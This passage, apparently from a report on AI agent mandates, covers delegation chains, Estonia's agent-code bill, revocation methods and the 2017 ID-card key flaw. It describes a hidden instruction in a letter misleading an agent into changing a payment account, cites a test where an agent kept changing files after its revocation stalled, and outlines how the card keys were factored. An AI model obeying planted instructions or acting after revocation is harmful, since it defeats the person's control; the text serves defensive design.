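The mandate also ends before the office reaches a decision. If the office has questions in December, Maria can answer them herself or grant a new mandate just for answering them. This is a little inconvenient, but a mandate that ran "until the matter is closed" could stay open for months after she had forgotten it. She can also end it early, as the next section explains.

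### Passing authority on

Maria's agent may want help from another agent, for example to translate a foreign employer's letter. Each further delegation may narrow the authority but never widen it. The receiving service enforces this by reading the whole chain of mandates and allowing only what every one of them permits. If P₁ is the set of actions that Maria allowed, P₂ the set that her agent passed on, and so forth, then the last agent in a chain of n mandates has:

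- permissions: P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ, the actions found in every set
- spending limit: the lowest limit in the chain
- expiry: the earliest expiry in the chain

Suppose Maria's agent may prepare and submit, and it allows the translation agent only to prepare. If the translation agent then writes a mandate allowing a third agent to prepare and submit, "prepare" is the only permission common to all three mandates. But the office would refuse the third agent altogether, because Maria's mandate allows only one level of sub-delegation.

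The rule does not limit the total authority an agent can hand out. If an agent with €100 to spend gives three helpers a limit of €100 each, no helper has more authority than the agent had, yet together they can spend €300. The agent must either divide the €100 between them or make them all draw on one shared counter. The counter has to reserve money before a payment goes out. Otherwise two helpers can check it at the same time, both find €100 left, and both spend it.

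Digital signatures make such a chain hard to forge. Maria signs a mandate that contains the agent's public key. The agent signs each request with the matching secret key. It uses the same key to sign any sub-mandate, which contains the next agent's public key. The office checks every signature in the chain, back to Maria's. Someone who copies the mandate cannot use it without the agent's secret key, and an agent that alters Maria's part invalidates her signature.

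Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) described a lighter scheme in *Macaroons*, a paper from Google and its academic partners. The service that issues a pass computes a tag from a secret key k and the pass's identifier. Anyone who holds the pass can add a restriction c, and computes a new tag from the old one:

t₀ = H(k, identifier), t₁ = H(t₀, c₁), t₂ = H(t₁, c₂)

H is a keyed function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The holder passes on only the latest tag, so the next agent can add a restriction but cannot recover t₁ and remove c₂. The service, which holds k, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the tag it received. This is fast and needs no certificates, but anyone who can use k to check a tag can also create new passes, so it suits a single service. Signatures are better where dozens of agencies must check the same mandate, because the public key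 they use to verify it cannot be used to issue one.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has come closest to putting agent mandates into law. On 17 June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal from an advisory board to create official digital identities for AI agents. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) presents these identities as a way to avoid giving an AI assistant access to all of a person's rights, services and data. The owner could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or drawing up a payment, and could also set a financial limit.

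Ilves describes the design under discussion in August as an extension of the delegation Estonians already use, and disputes some newspapers' reading that the plan meant legal rights for machines. A person would receive a second code in the same format as the personal code, probably beginning with a 9, and the state would hold it in a separate register. The code would identify the person's machines in general, so someone could replace one agent with another without applying for a new code.

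Tähismaa (2026) reported in *Ministeerium* that by September the economy ministry had chosen three uses to try first: summarising ten years of a person's blood tests, filing VAT and payroll tax returns, and using limited rights to pay bills through a bank. Registration would be voluntary and open to citizens, residents and e-residents, who are foreigners with an Estonian digital identity. One person could have several agents for different purposes.

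The ministry then narrowed the plan. Under the October draft, only individuals could register agents, one each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), summarising a report by the public broadcaster ERR, described both the change and the objections to the draft.

A smaller start is sensible, but the new limits fit poorly with the three trials. Businesses file most VAT and payroll returns, and they could not register an agent. An accountant could perhaps use a personal agent for a client's return, but the authority would then pass from company to accountant to agent, and the company would have to permit the last step. The limit of one agent also matters if people use the same code for several programs. If every program acting under Maria's code had all of that code's permissions,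 an attacker who took over the one that summarises her blood tests could also pay bills from her account. Tying each mandate to one program's key, as in the example above, would prevent this without requiring more codes.

#### Registration without strong authentication

The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government. It sent 11 pages of comments calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. No ministry had approved it by the deadline. Only the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister's office, approved it.

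Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, argued that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need a login and signing method about as strong as an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. Ansper warned that overall security could fall if people gave broad authority to an agent with weaker security.

The agent code is only an identifier, like Maria's personal code, so the agent also needs a credential. The ID card is a poor model for that credential because it requires a PIN, and an agent that files at 23:50 has nobody to type one. Its secret key therefore has to be ready for use on a phone or a server, where an intruder might reach it.

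Vahtras answered, Daily Baltic reported, that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. That addresses the fear of legal personhood but not Ansper's point, because a code is useful only if a service can verify that the right agent is presenting it. The codes give honest users a better option than sharing their PIN, but they also depend on cooperation. If Maria gives an agent her PIN instead of registering it, the service will still record the agent's actions as hers.

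Ansper warns against combining weak security with broad authority. The state could therefore require every agent to have a credential as strong as the ID card, or accept a weaker one for narrow mandates. A weaker credential might be enough to pay a €40 electricity bill to a known company, but it would not be enough to access ten years of blood tests, because nobody can undo that disclosure. On this reasoning, the medical trial should wait for the strong credential, but the bill-paying trial need not.

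Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. It would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code, according to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), but parliament must pass it before anyone can do so. The bill's stated purpose is to show whether a person or an agent acting in that person's name carried out an action, and to ensure that agents' actions are secure, verifiable and traceable to a particular person (Äripäev, *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise*, 2026). A register of codes could achieve much of the first aim, but the second depends on credentials and on checks at each service.

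### Where to check the limits

Estonia has divided the problem between two projects. The agent code belongs to an initiative on how a person grants authority to an agent. Reason Reserve, the Estonian Information System Authority's project, deals mainly with the institution that receives a request and must verify the agent's authority. It will also assess whether Estonia's existing identity and authorisation services are sufficient before it specifies new ones.

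A central register could make the whole decision. A service would check with the register whether this agent may file this application for Maria, and get back a yes or no. Every service would then apply the same rules, and Maria could see all her mandates in one place. But the register would also record which services everyone uses and when, and agents would stop working everywhere if it failed. Its categories would also multiply, as those for tax and customs already have.

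The register also lacks much of the information it would need to check the agent's limits. Only the benefits office knows which bank account it has on file for Maria and whether she has already applied for this child, and only her bank knows what she has spent this month. The service that holds such facts has to check any limit that depends on them.

Leaving everything to the services is risky because each must build the checks correctly. If 200 services built them independently, and each had a 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Attackers would look for the services with mistakes. If all 200 used the same tested software for reading mandates, a serious mistake would be much less likely, but any mistake would affect them all.

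The register should confirm that a mandate exists and is still in force, and the receiving service should decide whether the request fits it. The service should also be able to add its own conditions. Under the September plan, each service could decide whether to admit agents at all, and a bank could set payment limits or require a person to confirm certain transactions. If Maria and the bank set different limits, the stricter one would apply.

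This arrangement still cannot enforce a single monthly limit across two banks, because neither bank sees what the other has paid. Maria could instead set separate monthly limits of €200 at one and €100 at the other, which gives the same total without a shared counter.

Reason Reserve runs until April 2028. If parliament passes the agent code bill quickly, people may have codes well before services have tested ways of checking what those codes permit. Services could begin by letting agents view the status of an application, where a failed check does the least harm, and wait for the trial's results before letting them submit one.

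### When the agent is misled

Software could be tricked into misusing its authority long before AI agents existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates code) at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

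An AI agent is easier to mislead, since the letter from Maria's foreign employer could contain a hidden instruction to change the payment account. If the only safeguard is another instruction telling the agent not to change accounts, the agent will sometimes follow the wrong one. Under the mandate above, the change would fail even if the agent requested it, because the office's software compares the account in the request with the one on file and refuses if they differ. The software never reads the letter, so nothing in the letter can affect this check.

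Maria's confirmation works only if she sees what she is approving. A misled agent could tell her she was signing a benefit application while sending the office something else. The office should therefore write the summary from the request it received and show it to Maria through a channel the agent does not control, such as the signing app on her phone. The agent must not have access to that app or its PIN.

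The agent could still do some harm within these limits. The hidden line could make it enter the wrong date of leave, or do nothing until the deadline had passed. The mandate would permit the wrong date, and no mandate can compel an agent to act. Maria should catch a wrong date when she reviews the application before signing it. If the office has received nothing by the morning of the last day, a notice telling her so would help with the delay.

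A service's limits on an agent also stop applying once data has left the service. An agent that is allowed to read Maria's blood tests and browse the web could put the results in a message to a stranger, and the health service would have a record only of a permitted request. So a service should release only the data the task needs. If an agent needs to know whether Maria qualifies for a benefit, it is safer for the service to answer yes or no than to send her earnings record.

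### Agents that act for an agency

When the benefits office uses its own agent to process Maria's claim, the agent's legal power comes from the statute that lets the office decide claims, not from Maria's mandate. The office can't give its agent more power than the statute gives the office.

Giving an agent an agency's access is risky because that access is far wider than a citizen's. An office that pays benefits to any resident may be able to query the Population Register about more than a million people. An agent with the same access could look up any of them, and applicants may try to mislead it through the text they submit. The office can reduce the risk by issuing a token for each case. While the agent works on Maria's claim, the token would let it look up only Maria, her child and the other parent, so a hidden instruction to look up a neighbour would fail.

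People also need to know when an agency has looked at their records. Estonia's data tracker shows them which state bodies have looked, but agencies take part voluntarily and it covers only 22 databases. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reported that the government had approved a separate amendment to the Public Information Act to extend the tracker to about 300. The justice minister credited the tracker with exposing several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. If agencies also recorded which agent made each query and for which case, residents could challenge lookups unrelated to any of their cases.

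Issuing a decision raises a different problem, because many laws assume that a person makes it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an official at the Australian tax office had entered details into a template system, which produced a letter that appeared to waive interest on a tax debt in return for a lump sum. The taxpayer paid, and the office later demanded the interest. Most of the judges held that the letter did not bind the office, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. If courts reason this way about AI agents, an agency could disown a mistake in a citizen's favour after the citizen had relied on it.

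Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a specific law permits it and the agency has no discretion. Issuing a certificate that restates a register entry would fit this rule. The agency could issue it under an electronic seal, which works like a digital signature but identifies an organisation. A refusal of Maria's benefit that depended on judging her circumstances could not be fully automated. The agent could draft it, but an official with the legal power to refuse should read the file and sign the decision.

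That signature is useful only if the official has time to disagree with the draft. An official who must sign 200 drafts in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is enough to look for a missing document but not to reconsider a family's circumstances. The agency should base the daily number of drafts per official on how long a proper review takes, even if the agent can write them faster.

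## Withdrawing an agent's authority

Maria's mandate expires at the end of 30 November, but she may want to stop her agent sooner. Suppose at 14:00 on Friday 27 November she opens the draft application and finds that the agent has entered the wrong dates of leave, after she had corrected them once. She can withdraw the mandate in a minute, but the agent may keep some of its access for hours because copies of her permission already exist in tokens and scheduled jobs and with other agents.

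### From the decision to the last refusal

Maria should be able to withdraw the mandate on the register's own website, since a faulty agent might not pass her request on. She also needs another way to do it if she loses her card, such as a telephone line. Someone who has stolen her personal details could call to stop her agent just before a deadline, so a call should only suspend the mandate until Maria logs in and either restores or withdraws it. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed architecture for networks of agents, treats restoring a suspended credential and issuing a new one as different operations. The same distinction is useful for mandates, because the sub-mandates based on Maria's mandate work again if she restores it, whereas a new mandate starts with none.

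The register then records the change and sends it to the services that rely on the register. Maria's mandate covers only the benefits office, but the office may run several servers. In the example below, the agent received a one-hour token at 13:50. At 13:55 it left the finished form on the office's website, scheduled for submission at 18:00.

| Time | What happens | What the agent can still do |
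|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The register marks the mandate as revoked | Everything it could do before |
| 14:01 | The office's main server receives the change and refuses the agent | Upload documents to a second server, which checks only whether the token has expired |
| 14:50 | The token expires | Nothing new, but the scheduled form is still waiting |
| 18:00 | The office's scheduler submits the form, unless it checks the mandate again | Nothing |

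Maria stopped her agent at 14:00, yet an application with the wrong dates could go in four hours later.

If the agent had submitted the form at 13:55 instead, the application would have arrived under a valid mandate, and revoking the mandate would not undo it. Maria would have to withdraw the application as well. The page where she stops the agent should therefore list what it has already submitted.

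### How a service can check

The second server in the example accepted the token without contacting anyone. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes such tokens as extremely hard or even impossible to revoke, and an online check as usually worth the delay. A service has three main options.

A service can download a list of revoked mandates at regular intervals and look up each agent in its own copy. The check is fast and the register receives no record of which agent is using which service, but the copy is always slightly out of date.

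A service can send the register a live query before each action to check that the agent still has authority. The answer is current, but the service then depends on the register for every request. Stored answers may be out of date, so *OpenAgenet* recommends that a status result include its source, the time of observation and information about how fresh it is.

The service can also accept only tokens that expire quickly. The agent has to ask the issuer for a new token every few minutes, and the issuer refuses if Maria has withdrawn the mandate. The service doesn't have to check a list or send a query, but the agent can still use its last token after the withdrawal until that token expires.

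### How long a token should last

Take 100,000 agents that each act once every five minutes, or 12 times an hour. A fault in the model they all use forces the government to revoke every one of them at the same moment. If N is the number of agents, r the rate at which each acts, and T the lifetime of a token that services check offline, then:

- late actions, at most: N × r × T
- token renewals per second: N ÷ T, with T in seconds

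Agents can take up to 100,000 × 12 × 1 = 1.2 million actions after the revocation with one-hour tokens, and up to 100,000 with five-minute tokens. These upper limits assume that every agent had just renewed its token. If token ages are evenly spread, the expected numbers are half as large.

Shortening the token lifetime from one hour to five minutes raises the issuer's renewals from about 28 a second to 333. It also means agents stop sooner when the issuer fails. An agent with a fresh one-hour token can work through an outage of up to an hour, but one with a five-minute token stops within five minutes. Multiplying the two formulas gives N² × r, which does not contain T, so halving late actions by shortening the token lifetime always doubles renewals.

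The disruption continues after the outage ends. When the issuer has been down for an hour, all 100,000 agents need new tokens at once. An issuer built for 333 renewals a second needs five minutes to serve them, and one built for 28 a second needs about an hour.

Lists and live checks escape the formula, because their load depends on other things. The table assumes 200 services.

| Method | Late actions, at most | Requests per second | Longest outage agents can work through |
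|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, checked offline | 1.2 million | 28 | 1 hour |
| Five-minute tokens, checked offline | 100,000 | 333 | 5 minutes |
| Live check before every action, taking one second | 333 | 333 | None |
| List that each service downloads every minute | 20,000 | 3 | As long as services accept an old list |

Five-minute tokens are a poor choice for agents this slow. Each agent renews its token once per action, so a live check would require as many requests and leave almost no late actions. The list leaves fewer late actions than five-minute tokens and also requires fewer requests, because the number of downloads depends on the number of services, not the number of agents. With one bit per mandate, a list covering 100,000 mandates takes up only 12.5 kilobytes.

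The list also lets a service decide how out of date its information can be. The issuer fixes a token's expiry time when it creates the token, but a service can download a new list every minute and still accept an hour-old one if the register fails. It can also accept an old list for some actions and not for others.

All these figures assume that agents keep to their usual pace. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) argues that time limits suited to people fail for software because the damage grows with the agent's speed. Parakhin, who works for the login company Okta, simulated agents that made 100 requests per time step and counted the requests that went through after revocation. There were 6,000 with tokens that lasted 60 steps, 2,400 with periodic checks, 500 with a revocation notice that took five steps to arrive, and 50 with tokens limited to 50 uses. The settings largely determine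 these results, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it, but a limit on uses does cap late requests at any speed.

Maria's agent normally makes 12 requests an hour. An attacker who takes it over and sends one request a second could make 3,600 requests with a one-hour token, but only 12 with a token limited to 12 uses. Enforcing that limit requires counting uses across all the services that accept the token. If ten services accept it offline, each counts only its own requests, and the attacker can make 120.

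### When the status service is down

A service that cannot check an agent's status must either refuse the request or accept it unchecked. Suppose the status service is available 99.9% of the time and its 8.76 hours of downtime for the year come in a single outage. If every service refuses requests it cannot check, they will refuse about 10.5 million actions by the 100,000 agents.

If they fail open instead, they can still use their last list to refuse agents that lost their authority before the outage, so they miss only the withdrawals made during it. If people withdraw 100 mandates a day, about 37 withdrawals happen during the outage, and those agents take a total of about 1,900 actions after losing their authority. Failing closed would turn away about 5,500 permitted actions for each of these it prevented.

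That is too disruptive when an agent is only checking an application's progress, but it may be justified to protect medical records or a change of bank account, especially since an attacker who has taken over an agent might cause the outage deliberately by flooding the status service with queries. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for agents that operate computer infrastructure, makes the same distinction. If the component that carries out actions cannot get fresh revocation data, it refuses all high-consequence actions. The design also limits how long a component may store revocation data and records which version it used for each decision, so that investigators can later find actions that relied on an old version.

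Neither rule works well for an application made on the last day of the month. Maria could lose the whole benefit if the office refuses it, but accepting it could let a revoked agent file for her. The office can accept it provisionally, as it does with any application she hasn't signed yet, and check the mandate once the status service is back.

### Checking that the withdrawal worked

A message that the office has received the revocation does not prove that all its servers are enforcing it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

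1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sending system places a signed notice in its queue.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway, meaning every server that admits or refuses requests, confirms that it now refuses the agent.
6. No action by the agent takes effect during a set period of observation.

Researchers tested the gap between the fourth and fifth stages on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways. The researchers then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else running. The receiver still acknowledged and stored each notice, so the revocation looked successful from the sender's side. But of 225 requests in total, 112 reached the four cut-off gateways, which admitted them all, and every one took effect. The result was the same in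 all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every request.

The researchers chose how to divide the requests, so 112 out of 225 is not an estimate of how often such faults occur. The experiment shows that an agency can have a complete set of delivery receipts while half its servers still accept a revoked agent.

Another test used a live agent that chose its own next step. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 more attempts over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation notice got stuck, the agent made 344 more calls and 145 changes to files and databases. Refusals tend to make an agent give up, so an early refusal also prevents later attempts.

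Asking for the notice again does not always work, because in the software that Liu and colleagues used, the sender stops offering a notice once the receiver has acknowledged it. A better design would keep the notice pending until every gateway had confirmed it. Maria's page could then show "recorded" at 14:00 and "in force on all servers" only after the last gateway had confirmed.

### Tasks in progress

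The form scheduled for submission at 18:00 is a different problem, because the agent sends no new request through a gateway. The office's own scheduler acts on a permission it checked earlier. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives similar examples, including queued messages and retries that repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If Maria's agent had sent the form at 13:59 and received no answer, the office would refuse a second attempt at 14:03, but the first might have succeeded.

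Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compared ways of stopping a job that an agent had already scheduled. When they only cancelled the task, the system acknowledged the cancellation, but the job still took effect in both runs. It also took effect when they withdrew the underlying authority as well as cancelling the task. The job was stopped only when they added a check, which they call a fence, at the point where it would take effect. The fence also worked after a restart and against an old process that had loaded its data before the revocation. The study used only a few runs with simulated effects on a local system, so it shows why the check is needed but not how often real systems lack it.

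For the benefits office, the fence belongs in the software that writes to the benefits register. That software should look up the mandate in the same step in which it enters the application, regardless of earlier checks. Zhu and Wang also reject the common practice of treating no response as proof that an agent's authority has ended. Their protocol reports that the authority has ended, that it has not, or, as when a request times out with no other evidence, that the evidence is insufficient.

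### Sub-agents

Maria's agent passed some of its authority to a translation agent. Each of the translation agent's requests carries the whole chain of mandates back to Maria, so an office that checks the status of every link will refuse the request as soon as her mandate is no longer valid. The office doesn't need a list of sub-agents to do this. But if it gave the translation agent its own token after the first check, that token needs to expire no later than the token held by Maria's agent. Otherwise, in a chain of three agents with five-minute tokens, where each agent can obtain a token for the next until its own expires, the last could keep working for up to 15 minutes after the mandate ends.

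Cascading revocation, in which withdrawing one permission also ends those that depend on it, is harder when agents serve several people. Suppose that Jaan, the child's other parent, has separately allowed the same translation agent to prepare the application. If Maria withdraws her permission, Jaan's should still stand. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule. G is the network of all delegations, e is the one that someone withdraws, and reach(G) is the set of agents that at least one unbroken chain connects to a person with authority:

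agents that lose authority = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

The backslash means "except those in". An agent loses its authority only if every chain that led to it went through the withdrawn delegation.

They compared this rule with two simpler ones on recorded delegations from 500 runs of agent software. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation wrongly stopped a shared agent in all 320 cases where someone else had also authorised it. Following the delegations only within one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where the authority had crossed into another. A benefits office that cancelled only the agents in its own records would likewise miss any sub-agent that belonged to a foreign company.

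When several people withdraw their delegations at the same time, the software has to remove all of those delegations before it checks which agents still have authority. If Maria and Jaan both withdraw and the software works out each case separately, it finds Jaan's chain intact in the first calculation and Maria's in the second, so the agent keeps its access. In randomly generated networks, handling simultaneous withdrawals one at a time failed about 21% of the time to catch at least one agent that should have lost access.

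The exact rule assumes that one valid chain is enough to authorize the agent. If the law required both parents to agree, a withdrawal by either one should stop the agent. VERA also does not specify how to deliver the notice, so it cannot prevent the kind of delivery failure seen in the 16-machine test.

Other proposals act on the agent instead of the service. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's secret keys in secure hardware that destroys them when it receives a revocation signal. This works even if a service never checks for revocation, but not if the agent's device is offline or an attacker blocks the signal. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes heartbeat credentials, which avoid that weakness by requiring a parent agent to keep proving that it is still active. Its sub-agents lose their authority when the proofs stop, so a blocked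 message ends access instead of prolonging it. However, a parent agent's poor connection can also interrupt legitimate work by all its sub-agents.

### Revocation without a central register

The methods described so far depend on a register that services can reach. Some designers would prefer agents to carry credentials that no central body controls, so that no government or company could track every use or cut off everyone's access. Reid and colleagues object that, without a provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to announce that it has been withdrawn. Decentralised systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, but Reid and colleagues think this suits long-running agents badly. A 90-day job with five-minute credentials would need nearly 26,000 renewals, and an interruption of more than five minutes could stop it.

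*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes that agents publish signed records to several independent servers, called relays, which can store the records but not forge them. To revoke a delegation, its owner publishes a replacement record marked as revoked. Any service that follows the chain of delegations and finds this record rejects everything below it. In the paper's tests, the median time for a revocation to appear on all three relays was 337 milliseconds.

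That is fast, but the relays were running locally. They also do not synchronise with each other, so a service that consults one that missed the update will find the old record. The paper acknowledges that its design cannot detect relays that deliberately show different records to different users. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) describes a similar problem in another decentralised design. If an issuer changes the key it uses to sign agents' credentials while the network is split, one part receives the new key and the other keeps the old one until the connection returns.

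A shared ledger, such as a blockchain, addresses the disagreement by giving everyone one agreed sequence of entries. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes using one as a revocation registry. A service that reads an up-to-date copy before each action will see a revocation as soon as the ledger has settled it. But this is still a live check, so the service faces the same choice between failing open and failing closed when it can't reach the copy.

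These replies show that decentralised revocation can be quick when the network is working properly, but they do not answer the objection for a service that is cut off or receives false information. Estonia already has a central register of mandates and has little reason to give it up. The objection matters more for sub-agents that belong to foreign companies and work outside the connected services. For these sub-agents, short expiry may be the only limit Maria can rely on.

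### The legal time limits

European law allows far more time than any of these methods. Under Article 24 of the EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic identification and signatures, a provider that decides to revoke a qualified certificate must publish the revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request, and the revocation takes effect when it is published. Qualified certificates are used for electronic signatures that have the same legal force as handwritten ones.

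The regulation was written with people in mind. A thief who has someone's ID card still has to guess the PIN, but an agent's key may be ready for use on a server. At one action every five minutes, a single agent could act 288 times before its provider missed the 24-hour deadline, and 100,000 agents could act 28.8 million times.

The 2024 amendment to eIDAS introduced European digital identity wallets, which are apps that hold a person's credentials and attestations. An attestation is a signed statement about someone, for example that they hold a driving licence. A government could issue a mandate in the same form. The amendment also applies the 24-hour limit to qualified attestations. The European Commission's implementing rules of the same year give wallet providers 24 hours to inform a user that they have revoked the user's wallet. The accompanying technical framework lets issuers do without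 revocation for attestations valid for 24 hours or less.

A mandate in that form could stay valid for a day after Maria decides to withdraw it and still comply with these rules. The Commission can change implementing rules without a new regulation, so designers need to work from the version in force. They should treat 24 hours as the legal maximum and set a much shorter limit for agents, measured from Maria's request until the last server confirms the withdrawal. If every server at the benefits office downloaded a list of withdrawn mandates each minute, a two-minute limit would be realistic.

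### Acts after revocation

Some late actions will get through however short the limit is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that technical protocols can establish that an agent was authorised but not who is legally responsible for it. The law has to settle who is responsible, and it has long dealt with human representatives who keep acting after losing their authority.

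Under section 14 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, the withdrawal of a representative's authority takes effect against a public body only when it reaches that body. Maria's revocation reached the office at 14:01, so a form that her agent submitted at 14:00:30 would count as hers, even though she had already withdrawn the mandate. The office had not passed the notice on to all its machines, and its second server still accepted a document at 14:30. That document would not count as hers, because the office had already received notice.

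The rule protects an office that acts in good faith, but it was written for letters and doesn't settle whether a withdrawal has reached the office when Maria records it in a central register that the office could consult at any time. Under German private law, someone who has publicly announced a power of attorney can end it by a public announcement made in the same way, and a third party who should have known that the authority had ended cannot rely on it. By analogy, an office that accepted the mandate because it was in the register should be bound when the register shows that the mandate has ended. An office that chose one-hour tokens checked offline could not then blame Maria for what happened in that hour.

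EU payment law goes further in the customer's favour. Under the 2015 payment services directive, once a customer has reported a card lost or stolen, the bank bears the loss from later payments, however long it takes to block the card, unless the customer acted fraudulently. A law on agents could adopt the same principle, so that Maria is not responsible for anything her agent does after the register has acknowledged her request. Only the state and its agencies can shorten the delay, because they choose the token lifetimes and the servers.

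Such a rule could make agencies too cautious. An office that pays for every late action but not for wrongly refused ones has a reason to refuse whenever it cannot check an agent's status, even when refusing would do more harm than good. The law would need to protect applicants who miss a deadline because of such a refusal.

Maria may also want to keep the result of something the agent did after she withdrew its mandate. If the agent submits a correct application just before midnight on 30 November, minutes after the withdrawal, treating the application as void would deprive her of the benefit. The office could hold it as unsigned and let her adopt it within the usual 14 days. No such remedy exists if the agent read a medical record after the withdrawal.

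All these rules depend on knowing whether the act or the notice came first. An agent that an attacker controls can put a false time on its own records. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for signed receipts from the services that agents use, relies instead on when an independent log received each record. A receipt is invalid if the log's time is at or after the moment of revocation. The office and the register would also need clocks that agree. A one-minute difference would be enough to put the form from 14:00:30 and the notice in the wrong order.

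## Replacing compromised credentials across a whole country

When Maria withdraws a mandate, she stops one agent and disrupts only her own application. A flaw in the credentials can affect hundreds of thousands of people, who still need to see a doctor or file a tax return the next morning. Estonia faced such a flaw in 2017, and the Netherlands faced a break-in at a certificate issuer in 2011. Both governments kept accepting credentials they knew to be unsafe, because refusing them all at once would have stopped too many services.

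### The flaw in Estonia's ID cards

On 30 August 2017 an international group of researchers warned the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) that an attacker could calculate the secret keys of some ID cards from their public keys. The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The affected cards included residence permits and digital identity cards issued since October 2014, and all had a chip made by Infineon.

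The researchers had told Infineon in February, but Estonia got no warning from its suppliers. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) concludes that vendors' notices and the international warning systems both failed. Those systems were meant for incidents that had already done harm, and no attacker was known to have used this flaw.

The cards used RSA, a method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. To make a key pair, a chip picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, N. Anyone who can work out p and q from N has the secret key. Finding large random primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software took a shortcut. Cybernetica, the company that later criticised the agent code draft, explains the result in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*. Every prime the chip produced had the same form:

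p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here "mod M" means the remainder after division by M, and M is the product of the first 126 primes, from 2 to 701. M was the same on every card, so only k and a were secret. An attacker who guesses a correctly can find k with Don Coppersmith's algorithm, but a has about 2²⁵⁴ possible values, far too many to try. However, the algorithm needs only a quarter as many known bits as there are in N, and M supplies nearly twice that. The researchers could therefore replace M with a smaller divisor of M, for which far fewer values of a give different results. That left about 2³⁴ guesses, or 17 billion.

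Factoring one card's N would then take a single processor about 140 years, or a thousand processors seven weeks, and use about $1,000 of electricity. Attacking all 800,000 cards would have cost $800 million in electricity alone, so a mass attack was unlikely. But an attacker could afford to target one minister or company director, and the PIN offered no protection because the attacker would not need the card.

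### The decision to wait

Estonia could have revoked the certificates at once. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 experts who worked on or close to the crisis, lists what this would have disrupted: health systems, tax and customs services, financial transactions and the platform agencies use to exchange documents, all of which relied on the card. RIA found that in most of the nearly 5,000 services that accepted the card, signing on paper or appearing in person was no longer an acceptable alternative.

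Cybernetica estimated that new cards would have taken at least a year. The state would have had to choose a chip, program and test it, get it certified and buy the cards before the few staff at police service points could start handing them out.

The remaining option was to repair the cards people already had. Under Estonian law, a card's signatures have legal force only if the chip generates its own keys and never releases them, so nobody could load better RSA keys from outside. The chip also couldn't generate longer, 3,072-bit RSA keys. But it did support elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different mathematical problem and did not use the faulty shortcut. Engineers chose the P-384 curve, mainly because most operating systems and applications already supported it.

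It helped that Mobile-ID had moved to elliptic curves several years before, because much of the country's software was ready for them. Estonia also had a system for updating cards over the internet, which it had already used to replace wrongly coded certificates. Developers still had to change the card drivers, adapt service providers' websites and build a new way to encrypt files.

The government announced the flaw in early September, so people could stop using their cards, but the cards still worked. Valtna-Dvořák describes a race to finish the repair before the researchers published their method on 30 October. RIA released the software on 25 October and began mass renewals on 31 October. As the risk of an attack grew, the Police and Border Guard Board suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards from 3 November, 65 days after the warning and four days after the publication date.

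Waiting was defensible because the attack was expensive and few people knew how to carry it out. The lack of reported misuse supports the decision less than it seems to. An attacker who had calculated a key could make signatures identical to the owner's without leaving a trace on the card, and the victim might not have noticed for months.

### The pace of renewal

A suspended card was still valid as a physical document, but its holder could not use it online until they renewed the certificates. They could do this at home with a card reader or at a police service point. Cybernetica calls distribution the main weak point, because the update system could not serve so many cards at once. Technical problems appeared on the first day. People queued at the service points, and the police extended opening hours and set up weekend counters in shopping centres.

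By 8 December, 35 days after the suspension, about 330,000 cards had new certificates, an average of roughly 9,400 a day. At that pace, the other 430,000 would have taken another 46 days. The government set 31 March 2018 as the last day for renewal and planned to revoke the remaining certificates on 1 April, so about 3,800 renewals a day would have been enough to meet the deadline.

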